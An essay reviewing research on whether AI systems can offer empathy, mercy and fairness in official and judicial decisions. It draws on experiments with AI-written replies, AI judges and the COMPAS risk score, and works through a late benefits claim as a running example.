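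Labelling medical advice as AI-generated has a fairly small effect on how empathic it seems. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, compared three labels with 350 people in each group. Advice labelled "human" seemed more empathic than advice labelled "AI" ($d$ = 0.27) or "human + AI" ($d$ = 0.26). If this applies to letters from officials, an agency may lose as much perceived empathy by disclosing that an official wrote with AI help as by disclosing that a machine wrote the whole letter.

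The AI label therefore counteracts the benefit of a good reply. An earlier experiment in *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) varied both the actual source of a reply and the source recipients believed it had. People felt more heard when AI wrote the reply, but less heard when it was labelled as AI. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues, these effects roughly cancelled out when the labels were accurate. In their own helpline experiment, accurate labels cut the AI advantage by more than half, from 0.83 to 0.38 points.

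Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) describe the same two opposing effects in their review *AI-Generated Empathy*. However, newer evidence suggests that the penalty for an AI label is sometimes very small. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, with 641 participants, the label had no statistically significant effect on any rating. In the second, advice with an AI label scored lower for overall quality (3.60 against 3.91) and emotional empathy (3.08 against 3.41), but the other two ratings did not differ significantly.

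These results are more consistent with a small penalty for the AI label than with none. In the first experiment, every average was lower under the AI label than under the human one, and some differences fell short of significance only because the researchers had set a strict threshold. The researchers excluded 288 of the 931 participants for failing to recall their instructions correctly, so even some of those who remained may have paid little attention to the label. The participants were also reading advice meant for someone else, and a person who has just described her own grief may care more about who is answering.

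In four studies by Wenger and colleagues, participants chose a human reply over an AI reply 57% to 62% of the time, yet gave higher ratings to the AI replies they received. The last study used real situations from the lives of 148 people, who knew they would later get replies from the sources they chose. They chose a human 58% of the time. Among those who received one reply of each kind, the AI reply scored 0.26 points higher both for empathy and for making them feel heard.

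This comparison is limited because each participant rated an AI reply to a situation for which she had wanted AI and a human reply to one for which she had wanted a person. The human replies also came from strangers, and a friend's reply might have been rated higher. About a quarter of the participants chose AI most of the time, which supports Shany's concession that many people might prefer to deal with an AI system.

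### Prejudice or a reasonable discount

One explanation for the penalty is prejudice against machines. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* criticises the psychologist Anat Perry, Rubin's co-author, for assuming that only human activities are valuable for humans. It argues that the value of empathy does not depend only on what the recipient thinks of it. A parent's empathy can be good for a child who doesn't recognise it, and therapy could help people who avoid it because they dislike psychologists. But the parent does care about the child, so these examples show that people can undervalue real care, not that a reply has the same value when nobody cares.

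Perry offers a rival explanation in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026). She treats empathy as a costly signal, meaning one that carries information because people who lack the relevant quality would seldom make the effort to send it. Listening takes time and attention, so someone who listens for an hour probably cares. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) adds that genuine empathy changes what we expect from a person in future, including how close and committed they will be. Empathy that is automated or takes little effort gives us much less reason to change our expectations.

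Suppose, using invented numbers, that a friend who cares about you would write you a long letter after a bereavement with probability 0.6, and one who doesn't care would do so with probability 0.1. Receiving the letter multiplies the odds that your friend cares by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If a chatbot can write the letter in seconds, the indifferent friend might send one with probability 0.5, and receiving it then multiplies the odds by only 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. You would be right to treat it as weaker evidence of friendship, even if the words were identical.

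The experiments give some support to both explanations. In the medical study, the AI label lowered ratings of reliability ($d$ = 0.28) as much as ratings of empathy. Advice can be reliable even if nobody cares about the patient, so this looks like general distrust of AI. Whether that distrust is prejudice depends on how reliable the AI is. However, Rubin and colleagues found that the penalty came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care, as one would expect if people were discounting what a machine could not sincerely offer.

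Studies of perceived effort test the cost explanation more directly, but their results are mixed. Perry reports that perceived human effort strongly predicts how much empathy, trust and support people see in a reply. Wenger and colleagues also found that people felt more heard when they thought the responder had made an effort. But their participants thought the AI had made more effort than the humans, even though they knew which was which. Perhaps they were judging how much work the text would have taken a person. If so, people respond partly to the appearance of effort, which a machine can easily produce.

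Effort may matter mainly as evidence of caring. A naturally warm person can sympathise without strain, and we do not think less of her sympathy for that. The recipient wants to know whether anyone cares, and effort helps them judge. It is reasonable to discount a machine's words if the machine does not care, however much it costs to run.

This objection is a real argument for a human official, because better wording would not remove it. But the argument is stronger for friends than for officials. The woman who sent her form late does not expect closeness or lasting commitment from the benefits agency. She may still value another person taking her troubles seriously, but an official who just pastes in a standard paragraph of sympathy gives her little more than the software would.

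### Scarce empathy and unlimited sympathy

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) argues that human empathy has serious limits. People often avoid empathising because it takes effort, and they tire of it. They empathise more readily with members of their own ethnic or religious group, and they sometimes break rules of fairness to benefit the person they feel for. In the benefits office, the last claimant of the day might get less sympathy than the first, and a claimant from an unfamiliar background might get less still.

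AI does not get tired, but the claim that it is impartial needs more support. Inzlicht and colleagues base it on their own informal tests of ChatGPT. In an interview with the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Mark Thornton compares a language model to the statistician Francis Galton's 1906 experiment at a livestock fair, where hundreds of people guessed an animal's weight and their average came remarkably close. Individual errors cancelled out, and Thornton thinks that models similarly smooth away the clumsiness of individual human replies, which is a reason to expect good sympathetic writing from them. But errors cancel only when they are independent. If most writers in the training text feel less sympathy for some group, averaging their words will preserve that bias.

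Unlimited sympathy also has risks, several of which Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge. It can mislead people who don't know a machine is writing to them. Disclosure partly solves this, but someone who knows she is talking to software may still come to believe that it cares. Sympathy without judgment can encourage people to behave badly. People who get used to an always patient listener may find their friends disappointing, or lose practice at comforting others.

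Desmond Ong, who led the review of AI-generated empathy, worries especially that adolescents who take every problem to a chatbot will never learn to handle problems themselves. Loneliness pushes people to seek company, and a chatbot might relieve it just enough that they stop looking. These concerns are plausible, but they are about long-term use, which experiments with one or a few short replies cannot test. Much may depend on design. Some companion robots prompt older people to contact their families, and AI suggestions have helped volunteers on a mental health platform write more empathic messages.

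All of these experiments measured reactions to comfort or advice. Nobody who wrote a reply could grant or refuse anything, and Ovsyannikova and colleagues had asked both the people and the model for compassionate replies. A model could write the woman a moving letter about her child's illness and stop her payments in the same letter. Raters might well judge that letter more compassionate than a curt note from an official who had accepted the late form.

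## Mercy: departing from a rule for the sake of a person

The woman with the sick child most needs the agency to accept a form that came twelve days late. Many people would call that mercy, but it might instead be the correction of a badly drafted rule, or favouritism towards someone who writes a touching letter. Software may be better at some of these than at others, so it helps to separate them.

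### Equity, mercy and favouritism

Laws are written in general terms, and Aristotle pointed out in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that these sometimes give the wrong result in a case the lawmaker did not foresee. His remedy, which he called equity, is for the judge to decide as the lawmaker would have done had he known about the case. The woman probably has a claim to equity. If the drafters exempted claimants who are in hospital, they would very likely have exempted a parent at a child's bedside had they thought of it. An official who accepts her form for this reason is carrying out the drafters' purpose, and she owes him no special gratitude.

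A second claimant is also twelve days late, but nobody was ill. She knew the deadline and left the envelope unopened because official letters frighten her. The drafters had people like her in mind when they set the deadline, so equity does not help her. An official might still see that she will lose her flat if the payments stop, and that this is a very heavy penalty for being afraid to open a letter. If he accepts the form out of regard for her, he shows mercy, which means treating someone less harshly than the rule allows or requires. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture by the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez, distinguishes justice, which concerns what people deserve, from mercy, which is by definition undeserved.

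A merciful official has to notice things the form does not cover. He might phone the claimant to find out why her form was late, and hear in her voice that she is frightened. Then he looks for a lawful way to help, which is easy here because the regulations let the agency accept late forms.

Favouritism can lead to the same decision. The official might accept the form because the claimant is charming, or because she reminds him of his sister. One way to tell mercy from favouritism is to imagine a rude claimant in the same trouble, because a merciful official would help her too.

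A language model seems well able to exercise equity, since that mostly requires working out what a rule's drafters would have wanted, and the training text contains a great deal about what rules are for. Mercy is harder for a system that reasons about a rule's purpose, because that purpose may count against showing mercy.

### Judges who could stand in the dock

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Brennan-Marquez and another law professor, Stephen Henderson, make a much-discussed argument for keeping human judges that does not depend on outcomes. They think the usual defence of human judgment, that people catch errors which machines miss, will weaken as machines improve, so they base their own on role-reversibility, the condition that whoever judges could in turn be judged under the same process. In a democracy, they argue, people who make decisions should themselves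 be vulnerable to the effects of such decisions.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a stranger this year could be a defendant next year, and knowing this gives the decision a "there but for the grace of god" quality. They do not claim that this is why jury trials arose, but they think it explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons for keeping it. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors and judges when it has robot defendants. According to a review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the problem with a robot judge is that it cannot experience punishment as a human being can.

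The 2019 article is about democratic equality, but Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) connected role-reversibility to mercy in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*. They argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that mercy is central to a humane legal system, and that mercy is impossible to automate, "even in principle". They call the resulting reason for human judgment deontic, meaning that it is a matter of duty and would still apply if machines produced better results in every respect. The summary of Brennan-Marquez's 2026 lecture contains the weaker claim that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice. He may not have changed his mind, since the law school probably wrote the summary, but the difference matters because a later system might manage to automate mercy if doing so is only hard.

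Vulnerability plausibly makes people more merciful, but it doesn't reliably do so. An official who once lived on the same benefit may remember how frightening the letters were, but she may also remember that she never missed a deadline and have less patience with someone who did.

It is also unclear how real the possibility of changing places has to be. Any judge could legally become a defendant, but a federal judge is far less likely to face a burglary charge than the people she sentences for burglary, and she knows it. If the legal possibility is enough, it may do little to make her merciful. If a judge has to feel that she could easily have been the defendant, many human judges will not meet the requirement. The argument is stronger for juries than for salaried officials, because courts draw jurors from the same public as defendants.

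Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that role-reversibility is necessary when the judges are human, but treats it as a formal ideal, a condition on how decision-making is arranged that we value because it serves substantive ends. Human judges must meet this condition to achieve those ends. With AI judges, there may be another way to achieve them, in which case role-reversibility would no longer be necessary.

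How good this reply is depends on the end in mind. One end might be restraint, since people hesitate to authorise punishments they could suffer. A legislature whose members were subject to the AI court could provide some restraint when it set the sentencing policy. Another end might be that nobody stands above the process. A single system that tried ministers and shoplifters alike could arguably serve this end better than human judges do. But if the end is mercy, a legislature cannot provide it in advance for people it has not imagined. The AI judge would have to show mercy, and whether it could is the point in dispute.

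Mercy also has a drawback that Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's argument leaves out. When a claimant's income depends on an official's good will, the official has power over her, and she has a reason to flatter him. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that replacing officials' discretion with automated systems can bring society closer to freedom and equality. They draw on theories that treat both values as relations between people in which nobody dominates or ranks above anyone else. Shany worried that automated decisions rank machines above people, but on the view Sparks and Jayaram defend, the concern is that officials rank above claimants.

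This is a serious objection to depending on mercy, but a weaker one to equity, because there the official is answerable to the purpose of the rule. An agency could reduce the official's power without automating anything by publishing the grounds on which it accepts late forms and letting claimants appeal. That would help the second claimant only if the agency had anticipated fear of envelopes and included it among those grounds.

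### Someone who bears the weight

Weizenbaum objected to correct decisions made on unacceptable bases, but never identified a wrong that remains when nobody ends up worse off. The philosopher Christine Susienka proposes one in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026). She draws on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect people are entitled to simply because they are human moral agents, whatever they have done. She argues that when someone receives a life sentence, or learns that nobody will pay for a treatment that could save them, respect requires that the decision come from someone who appreciates what it means for that particular life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.

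On her account, an AI system that always reached the same conclusion as human experts could recommend a sentence, but it could not take responsibility for imposing that sentence on this defendant. A judge who only reads out the recommendation does not take responsibility either, so nobody does. This problem is separate from the difficulty of finding someone to blame for a mistake, because it arises even when there has been no mistake. It is worse where a relationship already exists, as between a doctor and her patient, because the doctor hands over a duty she owed to that patient.

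Susienka thinks that AI systems are the wrong kind of agent for this because they lack self-consciousness, emotions, bodies like ours, and the vulnerability that can give rise to compassion. Her appeal to vulnerability has an advantage over role-reversibility, since it applies to almost every human official. A judge who will never be charged with burglary can still fall ill or lose a child.

She also considers the reply that an unbiased AI court would treat everyone as equals because it would treat everyone the same. She answers that identical treatment differs from being taken seriously by another human being, equal and vulnerable. She also objects that statistical systems judge people by others who resemble them, which applies better to the risk score in the benefits case than to the language model.

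Susienka thinks the people who give up the decisions also lose something. Judges who have to impose a punishment, and feel what it does to someone, keep asking whether the law should allow it. If they stop deciding, they lose practice at asking, and citizens may come to think they have little to contribute.

None of this guarantees the woman her payments. An official could read her letter with care, feel the seriousness of the decision and still refuse, and Susienka would not object that the woman had been disrespected. Susienka's argument therefore supports a human decision more directly than a merciful one. It also requires more than a human signature. She writes that a life-changing decision about someone "ought not leave us cold", but busy officials may become as detached as the surgeons Weizenbaum described. If they do, her argument is a reason to change the office, but only a weak reason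 to prefer the current office to software.

She concedes that people who have suffered repeated bias from human judges might reasonably prefer an AI judge, and she does not want to rule that out. She also accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, although something is still lost. She would leave it to public debate to decide which decisions need a human being, and expects these to be mainly about liberty, health and relationships. Stopping the income of a family with a sick child might qualify.

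### Seeing the person behind the file

To show mercy, an official first has to see that the person in front of him needs it. The philosopher Janna van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law’s Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, calls this moral perception: seeing other people as beings with minds and lives that matter, and responding to them accordingly. Most of the time it takes no effort, as when a parent feels a child shiver and wraps her up. But people often misperceive those unlike themselves. Non-autistic people, for example, have long treated autistic people's gestures as meaningless. Following the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, van Grunsven holds that people can learn to see others better, and that this learning is never finished.

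She argues that law, at its best, helps with this work, partly through what happens in court. She cites the legal philosopher Iris van Domselaar, who thinks that meeting a citizen face to face can make a judge set aside the law's abstract categories for a moment. The judge can then use discretion when a rule applies to someone it should not. AI systems need data, and van Grunsven fears that their decisions will leave out anything about a person that nobody can record or count. She also thinks that machines cannot perceive people in this sense, because perceiving them involves being affected by them.

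Van Grunsven acknowledges that human perception can go badly wrong. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers, yet employers won 92% of the court cases in the ten years after it took effect. That figure is weaker evidence of biased judges than it looks, since employers may settle the cases they expect to lose. Still, it is a reason not to assume that more discretion means more help for people whom others overlook. The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 took away much of federal judges' discretion over sentences, and some liberal legislators supported it because they hoped to reduce arbitrary and biased decisions. Van Grunsven thinks this kind of remedy removes the ability to correct a bad rule along with the bias.

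Her argument about change over time is more persuasive. Human judges grow older and change their minds, and new judges with other views replace them. If many officials quietly accept forms from parents at a bedside, the agency may eventually notice and write an exemption. A system that projected past decisions into the future would never start that process. This argument applies better to a statistical score trained on old files than to a language model. A language model's training text includes criticism of old decisions, and its developers replace it every few months. But then each new version could apply different values to claimants without anyone having voted on the change. Van Grunsven ends by tentatively suggesting that AI could flag the kinds of case in which judges tend to see people badly.

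### Two experiments with AI judges

The claim that AI cannot show mercy has so far rested on philosophical argument. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran tested a similar claim by giving language models two cases that other researchers had given to American federal judges.

Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) used a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The appeal was based on a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to their *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The four versions of the case combined a sympathetic or unsympathetic portrayal of the defendant with a lower court decision that was either consistent with precedent or not. In an article about the study, the law professor Nancy Rapoport and a federal judge note that the AI model and the judges got the same packet of facts, briefs,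 and summaries of the statute and the lower court's opinion.

Sympathy influenced the 31 judges but not OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was strongly affected by precedent. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment responded much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran then tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, with "little success" according to the January 2025 version of their abstract and "no success" according to the October revision. They describe the model as a formalist judge, one who applies the legal rules and ignores everything else. Only about eight judges saw each of the four versions of the case, so the experiment gives at best a rough idea of how much sympathy sways judges in general.

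Posner and Saran's second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, used a case about a car accident. According to *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, on the legal blog Lawtee, someone gives a friend a lift, the friend is hurt in a crash, and the court must decide which jurisdiction's law applies. The experiment varied where the accident happened, which side deserved more sympathy, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule might require the court always to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, while a standard might leave the court to judge which state has the closest connection to the dispute.

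GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in 100% of its decisions, under both the rule and the standard. The 61 federal judges who had decided the same case did so 52% of the time. They followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper counts every departure from the law as an error, but warns that some departures under the standard may have been judges using the discretion it gave them.

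The second experiment provides little evidence about mercy, because neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party. But it shows how unreliable human judges can be on a technical question. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on Posner's April 2026 lecture, mentions that some of the judges made factual or legal mistakes.

Posner and Saran doubt that following the law more closely makes for better judging. In the introduction to their first paper, they ask whether GPT-4o was a better or worse judge than the humans, and observe that it decided like students, whom most people would consider unqualified to be judges. They think the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on centuries-old scholarly disputes about the nature of law. A *Washington Post* column, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research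 From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the human judges' fallibility and their superior wisdom may be the same thing.

By the test of the rude claimant, the judges' leniency in the war crimes case looks more like favouritism than mercy. The experiment varied how likeable the defendant seemed but kept the legal question the same. An unpleasant defendant could fairly complain if his conviction stood when a pleasant one would have gone free under the same law. Some judges may have seen the sympathetic facts as a reason to spare a man who did not deserve the full penalty, but the experiment cannot distinguish them from judges who simply liked him better.

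### Inability, training or virtue

The law students ignored sympathy too, although they can feel, so something other than a lack of feeling made them formalists. The same behaviour in GPT-4o is therefore poor evidence that a lack of feeling caused it.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. In each experiment, legal rules conflicted with justice in the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice, while the human participants balanced the two. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents changed little. Asking them to consider the parties' sympathetic features, or to predict what a judge would do,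 made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

So these models can depart from a rule, and readily do so when instructed. They were bad at weighing the rule against a person's situation to decide how far to depart from it, which is most of the skill that mercy requires. Someone who agrees with Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could add that leniency on instruction is not mercy, since the system is only following a different order. But a human official whose manager tells her to go easy on late claimants can still show mercy, because she has to decide which of them to spare. The experiments show a weakness in three models, not that every system must share it.

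Posner suggests that the weakness might come from judges' written opinions. These present what he calls the "official story", in which the law dictates the result, and leave out the sympathies and institutional pressures that helped produce it. A model that learns about judging from such opinions will learn to sound like them, and perhaps to decide like them. If he is right, the model's formalism comes from its training, and different training should change it.

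Differences between models give some support to this. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether to break a contract when a more profitable deal comes along and money can fully compensate the other side. When the person asking was not a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The experiment did not test mercy, but it shows that how strictly a model treats a promise is not a fixed feature of language models, and rigidity about rules may not be fixed either.

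Some studies that seem to measure leniency measure something else. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, language models returned guilty verdicts in 21% of cases, against 49% for human jurors. The gap might reflect a stricter standard of proof, and acquitting someone for lack of proof is not mercy. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared several models' sentences with the average sentence human judges gave. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did, which the paper treats as a sign of greater accuracy. This measure counts a judge as inaccurate whether he spares someone for a good reason or is harsh because of a bad mood. A system with a perfect score would never show more mercy than the average judge.

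In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a new nation whose cases go to a highly predictable AI judge, and asks whether it is a dystopia. Kieffaber argues that anyone who says yes cannot be a textualist, someone who thinks judges should apply the words of the law and leave its moral merits to others. On this account, textualism's only goal is predictability, and the AI judge is more predictable than any existing court. Those who still object are moralists about judging and have to defend a view about what is good. The dilemma is useful because it makes defenders of mercy say openly that they sometimes want judges to depart from the law. It is less compelling for textualists who also value other things, such as having elected representatives choose the judges.

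In the benefits case, the agency may accept late forms, so formalism allows it either to accept or to refuse the woman's form. Much of the discretion that officials use is of this kind. Neither of Posner and Saran's experiments tested it, because the sympathetic facts in them were legally irrelevant, whereas the agency may properly consider a parent's reason for missing a deadline. If Katz and Zamir's results carry over, a model told to apply the regulations strictly would probably stop the payments, and one told to do what is just would probably continue them, so the manager's instruction would affect the decision more than anything in the woman's letter.

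## Fairness: measurable patterns and the treatment of individuals

A model that follows its manager's instruction that closely would at least hold every late claimant to the same standard, which many people would call fair. But people use the word in two senses. One concerns the pattern of an agency's decisions, such as whether it wrongly stops payments more often in one ethnic group than in another. Nobody can see this in a single case, and it usually takes hundreds. The other concerns how the agency treats one person: whether it decides on the facts of her life or on what people like her tend to do, and whether it hears her side and explains the result.

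An agency can produce even outcomes across groups without considering each person carefully, and vice versa. If it drew lots to decide whose payments to stop, it would stop them at about the same rate in every group but give no claimant any real consideration. An official who listens patiently to everyone may still believe claimants from his own background slightly more often, without noticing it.

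### Four rates and the equation that connects them

The risk score in the benefits case estimates whether a late claimant has stopped being entitled to the benefit. Suppose the agency stops payments whenever the score reaches the cut-off. Each decision then has one of four results, which computer scientists set out in a table known as a confusion matrix:

| | No longer entitled | Still entitled |
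|---|---|---|
| **Payments stopped** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **Payments continue** | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The woman whose child was in hospital is a false positive if the agency cuts her off and she still meets all the other conditions. Most measures of group fairness are ratios of these counts. Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018), in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, explain the standard ones with a spam filter. In the agency's case, four rates matter:

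- **Base rate ($p$):** the share of a group's late claimants who have lost their entitlement.
- **True positive rate (TPR):** the share of those people whose payments the agency stops.
- **False positive rate (FPR):** the share of still-entitled claimants whose payments the agency stops anyway.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV):** among everyone whose payments the agency stops, the share who really had lost their entitlement.

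An entitled claimant who fears a mistake would want to know the false positive rate (FPR), while an auditor reviewing the stopped cases would want to know the positive predictive value (PPV). These two measures generally cannot both be the same for every group, although it seems reasonable to ask that they be.

To see why, take a group of $N$ late claimants. Of these, $pN$ have lost their entitlement, and the agency catches a share TPR of them, so $TP = TPR \times pN$. By definition $PPV = TP/(TP+FP)$, which rearranges to $FP = TP \times (1-PPV)/PPV$. There are $(1-p)N$ claimants who are still entitled, and dividing FP by that number gives

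$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times TPR.$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Here is an invented example with 1,000 late claimants in each group, and a PPV and TPR of 0.6 in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No longer entitled (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Correctly stopped | 300 | 120 |
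| All payments stopped | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly stopped | 200 | 80 |
| Still entitled | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

In each group, the agency finds 60% of the people who are no longer entitled to the money, and 60% of the people it cuts off are no longer entitled. Yet entitled members of group A are four times as likely to be cut off as entitled members of group B.

The agency could try to lower group A's false positive rate to 10%. If it kept the PPV at 0.6, its true positive rate in group A would have to fall to 15%, so it would find only 75 of the 500 people who had lost their entitlement. If it kept the true positive rate at 60% instead, the PPV in group A would have to rise to about 86%. That would require a more accurate score for group A, and a stopped payment would then be much stronger evidence against someone in group A than against someone in group B. The conflict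 disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

The derivation uses only counts of right and wrong decisions, so it applies whether a person or a machine made them. Suppose the most conscientious official in the agency reviewed the same 2,000 files. In each group, she is right about 90% of the people she cuts off and finds 90% of those who have lost their entitlement. Her false positive rates would be 10% in group A and 2.5% in group B. She would make far fewer mistakes than the score does, but people in group A who are still entitled would be four times as likely to be wrongly cut off as those in group B.

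The equation shows that somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters more, but it gives no reason to think that a human should decide the individual cases. When officials decide, usually nobody makes that choice, because each official sees one file at a time and nobody sets the overall rates. Software requires the choice, because someone has to set a cut-off before the first case arrives. Setting it means weighing a family's lost income against money paid to people who should not receive it, which looks much more like a job for a legislature than for a programmer or a caseworker.

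### The COMPAS dispute

This arithmetic became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a Northpointe product used in American criminal courts that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied people scored in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. That year the Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State v. Loomis*, allowed judges to consider such scores in sentencing.

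Chouldechova (2017) recounts the dispute over COMPAS in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have a low-risk score. Northpointe replied that about the same share of high-risk defendants in both groups went on to reoffend, so a high-risk score meant the same thing for each group. Other critics of ProPublica checked a related property, calibration, which requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. COMPAS roughly satisfied that too.

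Both sides were right about the numbers, but ProPublica compared false positive and false negative rates, while Northpointe compared PPVs. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so an instrument with equal PPVs could not also have equal error rates. With equal PPVs and equal true positive rates, this difference in reoffending would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The rest of the gap arose because COMPAS also identified a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did. Chouldechova had released a version of the proof by October 2016, and two other research teams reached similar results at about the same time.

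Some critics said ProPublica had set the cutoff for "high risk" too low, at scores above 4. Chouldechova shows that raising the cutoff to 7 still leaves a significant imbalance. She also calculates the effect of the imbalance under a simple policy that gives every high-risk defendant the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average penalty then differs between the groups by the gap between maximum and minimum, multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With penalties of one and three years and the invented rates of 40% and 10%, the difference is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 years, or about seven months of extra punishment on average for the group with the higher rate.

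The dispute may have been a real disagreement, because the two measures matter to different people. Equal PPVs matter to a judge who wants to rely on the score. Equal false positive rates matter to a defendant who would not have reoffended, because a false positive can send her to prison. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and the proof does not settle what is fair. The proof also takes the base rates as given, but courts can only count the offences that come to light. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its recorded base rate will be higher even if people behave the same everywhere. An instrument can then look well calibrated because the score and the record contain the same distortion.

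Human judges who read the same criminal records also inherit this problem. A score that has been fair so far may not stay fair. As Scantamburlo and colleagues point out, past error rates are a good guide only if the new cases come from the same kind of population as the old ones. Their example is a pregnancy test validated on teenagers and then used on middle-aged women.

### Judged by what other people did

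Even if the agency met every group standard it had set itself, the woman could object that it had decided her case using data about other people. Her score went up because others who had moved house had more often lost their entitlement. Shany and Susienka both make versions of this objection. Binns and colleagues put it more bluntly in the title of their 2018 paper on how people see algorithmic decisions: "reducing a human being to a percentage".

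Ordinary people raise similar concerns. For *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) ran five three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants first learned how machine learning works, then discussed invented cases about diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and law enforcement. They chose between systems that were more accurate and ones that were easier to explain, appeal against or oversee. They saw AI as good at mechanical tasks but tied to rigid criteria and largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgments. Many of their worries concerned what the paper calls negotiability, the ability to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around the system.

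Being able to negotiate with an official helps someone whose case doesn't fit the form. However, people differ in how well they negotiate, and if an official makes exceptions only for articulate claimants, the pattern of decisions becomes less fair. The workshops also took place in late 2019, before most people had used a language model. A system that can read letters is much less rigid than the one the participants had in mind, and it may instead make exceptions too readily when a letter is well written.

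The standard reply to the complaint about strangers is that human judgment also generalises. An official who believes the woman's letter does so partly because similar letters have usually turned out to be true. Someone with no experience of other claimants could not tell whether hers was plausible. If it is wrong to judge a person by what similar people did, then officials are wrong to rely on the experience that makes them good at their job.

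This reply defeats the general complaint but not some narrower ones, such as that the score uses too few facts. The agency can add more, such as a column for hospital stays, but the number would still describe a group rather than her. Her probability of 0.35 means roughly that 35 in 100 past claimants with her recorded features had lost their entitlement. The extra column would put her in a different group with a different rate. Everyone belongs to many groups, each with its own rate, and the data do not settle which rate is hers. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An official faces it too, but unlike a score with fixed columns, he can read her letter and decide that the hospital stay matters more than the house move. A language model may be able to do that as well.

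A second complaint is about how the agency uses the number. If 0.35 is accurate, about 65 of every 100 people in her position are still entitled to payments, and the agency cuts them all off. It could have telephoned her or asked for proof of her circumstances. It seems reasonable to use a generalisation to decide whom to telephone, but not to use it instead of telephoning, because much better evidence about this woman was easy to get. An official who looked at her new address and stopped her payments without asking would wrong her in the same way.

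That remedy is not available for predictions about the future. No one can find out in advance whether a defendant will reoffend, so a judge who has to predict must generalise. People may still think it unjust to hold someone in jail for what he has not yet done, but that objection applies to the prediction itself, whether a person or an AI makes it.

The reply omits one difference between the two kinds of decision-maker. Each official has their own half-conscious generalisations, so a claimant who is unlucky with one official might have been lucky with another. A single score applies the same generalisation to everybody. If the weight on moving house is wrong, it is wrong for every late claimant who moves, and none of them can hope for a more sympathetic official. However, an auditor can find that weight and change it, which can't be done with the private hunches of a hundred officials.

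### A hearing and an explanation

The woman might have had much less of a grievance if the agency had asked for her side of the story before stopping the payments. Lawyers and psychologists use the term procedural fairness for the combination of a hearing, reasons and respect. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, draw on a long tradition of writing about it. The legal theorist Lon Fuller held that a court differs from other ways of settling disputes because the parties take part by offering proofs and arguments. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron holds that legal procedures treat people as having their own view of how a rule applies to them.

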